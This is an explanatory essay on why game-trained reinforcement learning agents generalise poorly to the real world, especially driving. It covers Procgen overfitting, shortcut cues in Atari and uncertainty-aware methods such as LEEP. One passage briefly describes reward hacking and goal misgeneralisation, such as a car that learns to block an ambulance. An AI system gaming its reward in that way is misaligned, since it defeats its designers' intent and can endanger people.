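# Why reinforcement learning agents trained in games often fail in the open world, and what would close the gap

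## Reinforcement learning, and what games provide that the world does not

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a driving simulator, or a street. At each step, it observes something, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

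Between 2015 and 2019, reinforcement learning agents reached expert level or better in Atari games, Go, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Uptake outside games was much slower, which Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester attributed in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to research assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy. A policy that beats every human at a game may fail when the level, the physics, the other players or the goal changes. Driving is a good case for examining why, because it resembles a video game, with a moving picture and a handful of controls, but lacks most of what made the video games learnable.

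### The decision process

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$ in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ gives the reward for that step, and $p$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

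One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. An endless sum may not converge, so researchers either stop the episode after a fixed number of steps or shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward received now. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

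Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A driver, for example, cannot see what is behind a parked lorry. The partially observable version of the model, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function that maps each state to the observation the agent receives. A policy with memory can use the history of the episode to infer some of what the latest observation leaves out.

Most environments are really families of environments, and an extension called the contextual Markov decision process makes this explicit. Each episode has a context $c$, drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ and fixed until the episode ends. The context can change the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward, but not the set of actions. In a computer game, $c$ may be the random seed that generates the map, so each value of $c$ gives one level. For a car, Kirk and colleagues include the location,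 weather, time of day, destination and condition of the vehicle in the context. The car can observe some of these directly and has to infer others.

### Learning from trials

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly, and the best known of them is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Each round, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out, begins by running the current policy and recording what it met, what it did and what reward followed. A second learned function estimates the return to expect from each state. The difference between how things went after an action and how that estimate had them going is the action's advantage, $\hat{A}$. The algorithm then changes the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One batch of trials is noisy evidence, and a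 large step on it can ruin a good policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clipping, which removes the incentive to push $r$ outside a narrow band around 1. After the update, the new policy collects new trials and the process repeats. The policy learns only from situations that some version of it has reached.

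A two-player game also needs an opponent, and self-play supplies one by having the agent play copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts from random weights. One network, together with a search that tries out continuations, chooses the moves for both sides, so the opponent needs no separate training and improves exactly as fast as the learner. Each finished game is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and training then adjusts the network to predict that score and to favour the moves that the search preferred.

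An agent that trains only against its current self may learn to beat just one style of play, so developers vary its opponents. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For StarCraft II, DeepMind trained a league of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

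### What agents achieved, and on what terms

The first results came from classic Atari games, which DeepMind's deep Q-network played from the screen image. The network learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports the network's scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. Kirk and colleagues point out that the standard Atari test measures a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in.

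DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated a world champion at Go in 2016. AlphaZero followed a year later and learned without human games. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo. It had played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. Skill did not carry over between games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi plays Go badly.

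Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other in real time, with most of the map hidden. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019 after ten months of training. The match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters and without items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided the order of the agent's purchases, and the agent received about 16,000 numbers from the game engine at each step instead of an image. OpenAI then let the public play against the agent, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all.

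AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, faced fewer restrictions. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it played the full game under professionally approved conditions and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that it reached that level only when training began from human demonstrations, and that each agent in the league then went through up to 200 years of play in 14 days.

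### What a game supplies and a road does not

Berner and colleagues argue that complex video games start to capture the complexity and continuous nature of the real world. They have a point about complexity, since Dota 2 has hidden information, long games and far more possible actions than chess. But what Dota 2 provides to a learning agent is much closer to what chess provides than to what driving on a real road does.

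A program that implements the rules of chess simulates the game exactly, because the rules define it completely. AlphaZero had those rules and used them to work out what each line of play would lead to. The simulation also runs fast enough that AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours on several thousand processors. Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for what happens on a road, so a driving simulator has to approximate tyres, sensors and people, and someone has to check each approximation. Training on the real system avoids the approximations but loses the speed of simulation, since there is often only one copy of the system, and it is slow, fragile or expensive to run.

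Games can also be paused or slowed down. In most benchmarks, the environment does not change until the agent has chosen an action. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 training games at about half normal speed, because its machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the game keeps running while the agent decides, using a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and works the joystick with motors. Even without counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action, about 165 milliseconds passed between a signal on the screen and the joystick's response, enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel four and a half metres.

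Games can also be reset. After a loss, the learner starts again from a clean position and has lost only computing time. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that robots find it harder to learn without resets than with them, and much harder when they work from camera images. A car learning on public roads cannot go back and replay the last two seconds before a collision ten thousand times. Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor substitute, because violations of safety limits are very rare in the logs of real systems, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe.

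A game also has a score, and the score defines the goal. A chess policy that wins more often is better at chess. This holds even when designers train on something else. OpenAI Five received extra reward for events such as gathering resources. Team members chose the mix of rewards from their knowledge of the game, but they could always check it against games won. Driving has no such score. A good trip is safe, quick, legal, comfortable and considerate, and these goals conflict. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still listed the lack of a robust way to evaluate a driving reward among the field's problems.

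Games are closed as well. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. StarCraft II offers around $10^{26}$ choices at each step, too many to search, but the publisher's code still determines everything that can happen in a match. A driver has only a few actions (steer, accelerate, brake, signal) but can meet endless kinds of rare events, such as a mattress in the fast lane, a flooded underpass, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A game's rules change when its publisher releases a new version, whereas roads can change without notice. When Dota 2's publisher released a new version, OpenAI adapted its network and trained it further, moving to the last such version eight days before the match with OG.

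Finally, chess and Go give the learner a single opponent whose interests are directly opposed to its own. OpenAI gave Dota 2 the same structure by subtracting the other team's reward from the agent's own. Opposed interests make a copy of the learner a reasonable substitute for an unfamiliar opponent, because in a two-player game of this kind, a strategy that no opponent can beat works without knowing who the opponent is. On the road, by contrast, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are pursuing their own goals. They mostly share the car's goal of avoiding a collision, and they rely on habits about who goes first that differ from one town to the next. A copy of the learner lacks those habits unless it acquired them in training.

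### Three failures that people run together

An agent can succeed in training and fail in the world for quite different reasons. Suppose a developer trains a driving policy in a simulator on 200 generated junctions.

The policy may fail at a new junction from the same generator, even though the physics, the reward and the other cars are unchanged and only the context $c$ is new. Kirk and colleagues measure this with the generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen ones. The gap is easy to measure because the simulator can produce as many unseen junctions as needed. A small gap does not show that a policy is good, since a policy that acts at random scores equally badly on both sets and has a gap of zero.

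A policy may also handle every junction the generator can make and still fail in a real car because the simulated brakes engaged a fraction of a second too early. More simulated junctions with the same brakes will not reveal this error. In the contextual model, the real contexts come from a different distribution than the simulated ones. Even small physical differences can hurt performance. Javed and colleagues trained policies to play six Atari games on one robot, then moved them to a second, identically built robot, and the policies did worse in all six. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but consistently missed the ball by a small margin. Further training on the new robot improved play in the two games where they tried it. The gap between a simulator and a car is likely to be much larger than the gap between two copies of one robot.

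The remaining fault is an incomplete task, which can occur even in a perfect simulator. Suppose the junctions are varied and the brakes are simulated exactly. If the reward counts only progress and collisions, the car can learn to block an ambulance because nothing in the reward counts against it. If no one ever put a police officer in the road during training, the policy has no sensible response to one. Neither of the other two tests catches this fault, because both compare scores. A score computed from an incomplete reward can be equally high on training levels, on unseen levels and on the street, so somebody has to notice that the car is doing the wrong thing.

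Several mechanisms produce these faults, and one accident can involve more than one of them. A policy can memorise its training levels. It can also act confidently when its training did not provide enough information to determine which environment it is in, which researchers model as an epistemic POMDP. If a simulator is wrong, training can produce a strategy that exploits the error. Reward hacking means collecting the specified reward in a way the designers did not intend, while in goal misgeneralisation the agent competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. Self-play can settle on a convention, such as who yields at a narrow bridge, that works well among copies of the agent but is unknown to human drivers.

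## Learning the training levels instead of the task

A policy that has played the same ten levels a million times can do well on them without having learned the game. Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely when a good return follows it, regardless of which feature of the screen prompted the action. Suppose that in one level of a platform game, a cloud hangs above the first pit. A network that jumps when it detects the cloud earns the same reward as one that jumps when it detects the pit, so training on that level doesn't favour detecting the pit. In the next level, where the cloud is somewhere else, the network that relies on it will jump at the wrong time.

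A policy trained on only a few levels can memorise them, learning to recognise each level and repeat the actions that worked there. Memorising gets harder as developers add levels, but however many they add, the policy can still rely on a misleading cue if the game's code makes that cue hold in every level.

Neither fault lowers the score on the training levels, which is the score Atari research long reported. Some researchers tried to make memorising harder by adding randomness, for instance with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the last action whatever the agent chooses. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, call such fixes superficial because the agent keeps encountering nearly identical states.

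The better check is to hold some levels back and measure the generalisation gap. In symbols, the definition that Kirk and colleagues give amounts to

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{train}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \text{test}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right]$$

Here $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. The first term averages it over the training levels and the second over the test levels. Researchers call this zero-shot generalisation because the policy gets no further training before the test. In the standard Atari test, the training and test levels are the same, so the gap is zero for every policy.

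### CoinRun and Procgen

To measure the gap properly, researchers needed a game with an unlimited supply of levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called CoinRun, built at OpenAI. The character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A random seed determines each level, so the experimenter can decide exactly how many levels an agent trains on.

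They trained nine agents with PPO, each for 256 million steps, on a simple game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over things. Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a newly generated level in every episode, about two million in all. They then tested every agent on levels it had never seen, from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels overfitted substantially, doing much better on their own levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on the test.

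A deeper network, taken from a DeepMind system called IMPALA, did better on unseen levels at every training-set size. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed set of 500 levels with the standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the image with coloured rectangles. All of them helped, but making the agent act more randomly during training helped most, perhaps because random actions push it off the path it would otherwise memorise.

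The following year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, including CoinRun, each with its own level generator. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, the training score also rose as the set grew. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of difficulties in a large set, where easy levels teach skills that the agent needs on hard ones.

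The experimenters also imitated Atari training directly. Agents always began on the same first level, moved on to the same second level if they succeeded, and returned to the first when they failed. They became competent on the first several levels of most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. The training curve showed steady progress, but when the experimenters shuffled the order of the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

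In *Understanding the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Yang and colleagues tested several explanations for why agents fail on new levels of procedurally generated games. They found that the agents were limited by their inability to use visual features to predict the right action on those levels. The features themselves carried over, so the problem was not that the network couldn't recognise, for example, a pit drawn in a new style.

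### What a score on unseen levels measures

A generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing what an incompetent player would score. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) studied eight Procgen games, training PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps and testing them on 100 others. He also ran a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random on the same levels, and he calls its score the random floor.

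The comparison exposed a choice that most researchers had never discussed, which is whether the program samples from the policy's action probabilities at test time or always takes the most probable action. The two rules can produce very different play. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 with sampling, about five times the 1.17 scored by random play, but only 0.60 on the same unseen levels when they always took the most probable action.

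Always taking the most probable action can be worse than acting at random. Keshari suggests that when a network only slightly prefers one action, always taking it can trap the agent in a loop that fails every time, whereas random moves would eventually break out. Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 action codes do the same thing in a given game, so a more probable move can lose to a less probable one because its probability is split among codes. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent codes before choosing an action. The score in Miner stayed below the floor, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't prove the first. Sampling actions isn't always better, though. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher in all six runs.

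Heist, a maze game with locked doors, shows why scores should be compared with random play. After a longer run of 25 million steps, sampled play scored 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.15 on the same unseen levels, so what the agent had learned about its 200 training levels gave it no measurable advantage on others. At 8 million steps, sampled policies clearly beat random play on unseen levels in five of the eight games.

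Keshari inspected the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the code that runs the test does not set this explicitly. The original Procgen code is among the eleven, and it handles training and unseen levels the same way. The finding that the gap shrinks as levels are added therefore stands, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. Results that rank methods by a small difference in gap are less secure. On Heist, he found a statistically significant difference in gap between two network designs, but both scored near chance on unseen levels, so the difference is little evidence of which one generalises better.

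His agents were weak because they trained for a fraction of the 200 million steps used in the original experiments, and he tested only one algorithm, on the benchmark's easy setting. Better-trained policies tend to be more decisive, which should bring the two rules closer together, as they already were in Starpilot, where the policy was most decisive. The exact Miner figures may not hold for a strong agent, but the case for reporting random play does not depend on them.

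### From ten traffic scenes to fifty thousand

The same experiment can be run on driving, with traffic scenes in place of game levels. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on between 10 and 50,000 scenes from a dataset published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each scene lasts nine seconds and provides a road layout and every road user's starting position and destination. The version of the experiment described here does not use the recorded human behaviour. During training, copies of the policy control every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Each copy earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training runs for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

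In the test, the policy drives one car while everyone else follows the path recorded in the original traffic. The score is the share of runs in which the policy's car reaches its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road. To make the test hard, the figures below use only the 200 of 10,000 held-out scenes in which the car's path crosses the most other paths. Each scene is run ten times. A collision counts as the policy's fault if its car drove towards a vehicle in front of it.

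| Training scenes | Score | Runs with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 46.2% |
| 100 | 0.598 | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 4.9% |

When trained on ten scenes, the car fails more than two-thirds of the time. The policy receives the positions of other road users and the shape of the road as numbers, so it can't overfit to clouds or background colours. It still overfits, presumably to the layouts and encounters in its training scenes.

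Most of the improvement comes by 1,000 training scenes. Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the failure rate from 40% to 13%, while 10,000 scenes reduce it only to 11% and 50,000 to 9%. The last drop is small enough to be partly noise. Cornelisse and colleagues quote an error of about ±0.7 percentage points, which assumes 2,000 independent runs, but these runs repeat only 200 different scenes, so the true uncertainty is larger. At-fault collisions rose slightly between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes, by an amount within the error.

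The curve flattens partly because of the test. Recorded cars do not react, and some cut in so abruptly that avoiding them is almost physically impossible, so no amount of training would bring the score to 1. The test scenes are also harder than most of the training scenes, in which road users seldom get in each other's way, so another thousand training scenes may add few difficult encounters. The training budget and the small network stayed the same throughout, and either could have limited the score. Finally, in training the policy drove only among copies of itself. Adding half an hour of human driving data to the training raised the score at 50,000 scenes to 0.931, so the number of scenes was not the only limit.

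The experiment cannot separate these causes because it reports only scores on held-out scenes. Computing the generalisation gap also requires matching scores on training scenes. If the 50,000-scene policy also fails on 9% of equally difficult training scenes, it has stopped overfitting and its remaining failures have other causes. If it almost never fails on those training scenes, more scenes would still help.

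### What more levels cannot teach

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. The opponent moves this way in every ordinary game, so playing more of them would not expose the problem. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the network do not reveal it either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, just as they would for an agent that plays properly.

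To expose such cues, the researchers altered the games by overwriting values in the emulator's memory while the game ran. In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which should make the game easier if anything. Other changes stop the traffic the chicken must cross in Freeway, line up the drifting ice floes in Frostbite, or only change a colour. The researchers tested agents on about thirty such variations of 17 games. The agents included deep Q-networks (DQN) and several of their successors, PPO, and IMPALA, which trains on many copies of a game at once. All had trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, with sticky actions.

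For 15 of the games, volunteers recruited online also played one variation each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered game for another 15. Scores on both versions were as follows.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
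| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: player and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

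Even IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half its score above random play in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13, did slightly worse in Bank Heist, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the new maze is a different level that is no simpler than the old one.

The comparison favors people in some ways. They always played the altered game second, so they had more practice by then, and they could keep learning during the 15 minutes while the agents' weights were frozen. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its score and still beat them easily. Some changes remove enemies, which makes the game safer but also takes away the points an agent could earn by shooting them. The preprint also gives the number of volunteers as 128, 134 and 160 in different places. These problems don't explain why an agent that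 wins at Boxing by more than 90 points stops winning when its boxer turns red.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive a simplified form of the on-screen objects instead of the raw image. Colour changes had little effect on most of these agents, but most changes to the rules of play still affected them. An agent that knows where the objects are still has to learn which of them to follow, and the score of one that received a list of objects fell from 19 to −20 in the altered Pong.

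More training on ordinary Pong would not have helped, because the opponent's paddle tracks the ball in every game. Generated levels have the same limitation. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, so a policy that runs right and a policy that looks for the coin earn the same reward, whether there are 100 levels or two million. Testing on unseen levels would not distinguish the two policies either, because the same generator made those levels.

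Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of test. In the first, the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, and in the second, they come from a different one. CoinRun, Procgen and the driving experiment are all of the first kind. They also criticise benchmarks that rely on random generation alone. A seed determines everything about a level, so an experimenter cannot easily hold back all levels with wide pits from training, for example, and then test the policy on them. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation with features that the experimenter can set directly.

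The driving policy trains only on situations that Waymo's cars recorded in nine-second clips, and it receives only the part of that data that the simulator passes on. This includes its own state, nearby road users, and the edges, lanes and lines of the road. It does not include traffic lights, so the policy could train on every scene in the dataset and still be unable to detect a red light.

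## Acting in an unfamiliar place under uncertainty

An agent trained on a finite set of levels is still uncertain about the next one. A driving policy trained only at junctions with signs, for example, has not learned whether traffic from the right goes first at a junction without them. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes the problem the agent faces, and that standard reinforcement learning trains it for a different problem.

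### How a fully visible task becomes partly hidden

Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that identifies the otter enclosure unambiguously. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps because they earn more reward than peeking. In new zoos, it misreads some maps. If it reads 80% of them correctly, peeking would succeed 15 percentage points more often, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

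The map shows the otters' location, so the task is fully observed. But several ways of reading maps fit the training examples, and they give different locations on the new map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from this robot.

Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let $M$ be a complete environment, including the levels the agent never saw. A prior $P(M)$ gives the probability of each environment before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with $D$ to give the posterior $P(M|D)$. In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one environment from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, where $s$ is the current state within $M$, but the agent observes only $s$. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, unlike the uncertainty of a dice roll.

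Proposition 5.1 of the paper connects this problem to performance after training. Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $M^{po}$ for the epistemic POMDP, it states

$$J_{M^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

If the true environment came from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP, because both average the same returns over the same posterior. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one to deploy.

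Standard training instead optimizes the policy for the training levels, as if they were the whole environment. When an agent can observe the full state of a decision process, at least one best policy needs no memory and always takes the same action in a given state. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random.

### Guessing again after a wrong guess

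Ghosh and colleagues show the difference with a task that is almost ordinary image classification. The agent sees an image and guesses its label. If the guess is correct, the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again on the same image.

Suppose there are ten labels, the agent's first guess is right 80% of the time, and it gets at most ten guesses. A policy with a fixed action for each image repeats its first guess. In the 20% of episodes where that guess is wrong, it is wrong ten times, so it averages $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ mistakes per episode. An agent that remembers its guesses can eliminate labels instead. If it tries the other nine in random order, it makes four more mistakes on average after the first, so it averages $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ mistake per episode. Both agents recognise images equally well. If they classify the training images perfectly, neither makes a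 mistake in training, so training does not favour the one that eliminates labels.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, with a limit of 20 guesses. They compared it with a version that guesses at random after its first mistake and an agent that tries labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training images, but the deep Q-network did worst on new ones.

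An agent without memory can avoid repeating the same mistake forever only by randomising its guesses. With no limit on guesses, the best such policy picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. In the example above, that means choosing the favourite 40% of the time. The agent then makes many wrong guesses on images it would have got right by choosing the favourite. With a limit of ten guesses, it averages about 2.6 wrong guesses per image, more than if it always repeated the favourite. With a limit of 20, it averages about 3.3, against 4 for repetition, so randomising helps only when getting stuck would lead to enough wrong guesses.

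This fits Keshari's finding that the same Miner networks scored far better with sampled actions than with the most probable one. But the randomness has to be in the right places. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns in which the goal is at either the far left or the far right. A good policy without memory picks a side at random on the first turn and then sticks to it. In a tree with ten turns, this policy reaches the goal half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way on each later turn, it succeeds only 19% of the time.

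A policy can even be the best choice in almost every environment that fits the training data and still do badly on average. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 1 point in 99% of those environments and loses 200 in the rest, while doing nothing scores zero. The manoeuvre averages −1.01 points, and tossing a coin between the two options would halve that loss.

### Training policies to disagree

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible Procgen games or roads. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which draws four random samples from the training levels, with replacement, and trains one policy on each using PPO. Each sample represents one environment that the training data might have come from.

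LEEP then combines the four policies. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it takes the highest probability that any of them assigns, written $h(s,a)$ here, and divides it by the total over all actions $b$ so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{LEEP}}(a|s) = \frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{b} h(s,b)}$$

If all four policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, so does the combination. If one policy reverses those numbers, the combination gives each direction 0.5. The agent therefore acts decisively where its policies agree and tries more options where they don't. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combination, which stops the four from developing strategies that no single policy could follow.

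Ghosh and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that the combined policy's return is at least the average return of the separate policies minus a term that grows with their disagreement. The bound is very loose because it multiplies the average disagreement by about 14,000 when the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1. In practice, they chose the size of the penalty by trying several values on the game Maze.

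After training on 200 levels in four Procgen games with large generalisation gaps, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so averaging over several networks explains only part of the gain.

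*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports scores for LEEP and for its own method, ExpGen. Both methods train an ensemble, but ExpGen switches to a separately trained exploration policy when the ensemble's members disagree. All three methods in the table were trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps.

| Game and levels | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
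| Maze, unseen | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist, training | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Heist, unseen | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

LEEP closes part of the gap and ExpGen closes considerably more, which suggests that deliberate exploration helps more than spreading probability over the ensemble's top-ranked actions. But uncertainty is only part of the problem. In BigFish, LEEP scored 4.9 and ExpGen 6.0, while IDAAC, which learns the policy and the value estimate in separate networks, scored 18.5.

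LEEP has no memory, so it cannot try options and rule out the ones that fail. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that its four policies are a crude sample of the possibilities. All four also learn from subsets of the same levels, so in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, they can all learn to run right.

### Memory, tests and planning

A policy with memory can change its behaviour during an episode without changing its weights. If a car's tyres have less grip than usual, a single camera image may not show it, but the way the car responded when it last braked does. A network that keeps a record of recent actions and observations can use that response to leave a longer gap to the car ahead. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats such unobserved changes in the dynamics as a form of partial observability, alongside noisy or blocked sensors,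 and notes that memory can in principle handle all of them. The policy still has to learn during training how to use this information, so the training environments must vary in grip.

Some agents carry their memory from one attempt to the next. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on records of PPO agents improving at their tasks. Given its own history on a new task, the transformer can continue the pattern of improvement without changing its weights. In small grid worlds, it improved over repeated attempts even at four types of task absent from its training.

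This kind of adaptation can be unstable. With an earlier version of the method, one unlucky episode often lowered performance for the next several. Zhang and colleagues added the network's prediction of future return to the history it takes as input. On a task that involves unlocking a door, the share of episodes that scored at least 5% below the previous one fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. On one of two tasks that involve crossing lava, that share rose from 3.7% to 5.2%. The agent can also learn from walking into the lava, because it starts the next episode with its memory intact, whereas a car has to adapt before its first crash.

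An agent can also act to find out where it is. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The training data contain only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. A common approach to learning from recorded data penalises actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and an agent with a large enough penalty plays the first machine forever. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent with memory on many possible versions of the second machine. Given 100 plays, this agent tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever seems better. Its gain when the second machine is better is much larger than its small loss when that machine is worse.

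They then scaled the idea up to simulated robots. Their method, NEUBAY, learns 100 models of the environment from recorded data and trains a policy with memory inside them. Each imagined run stays in one model, so the policy has to infer from experience which one it is in. NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but its average on each of the four groups of tasks was below that of the best competing method. It did worst where the data were of medium quality but covered a narrow range of behaviour, ranking among the best in 3 of 15 such cases. Recordings of ordinary driving are probably closer to that category, since competent drivers rarely do anything unusual. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but would be hard to do with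 a car.

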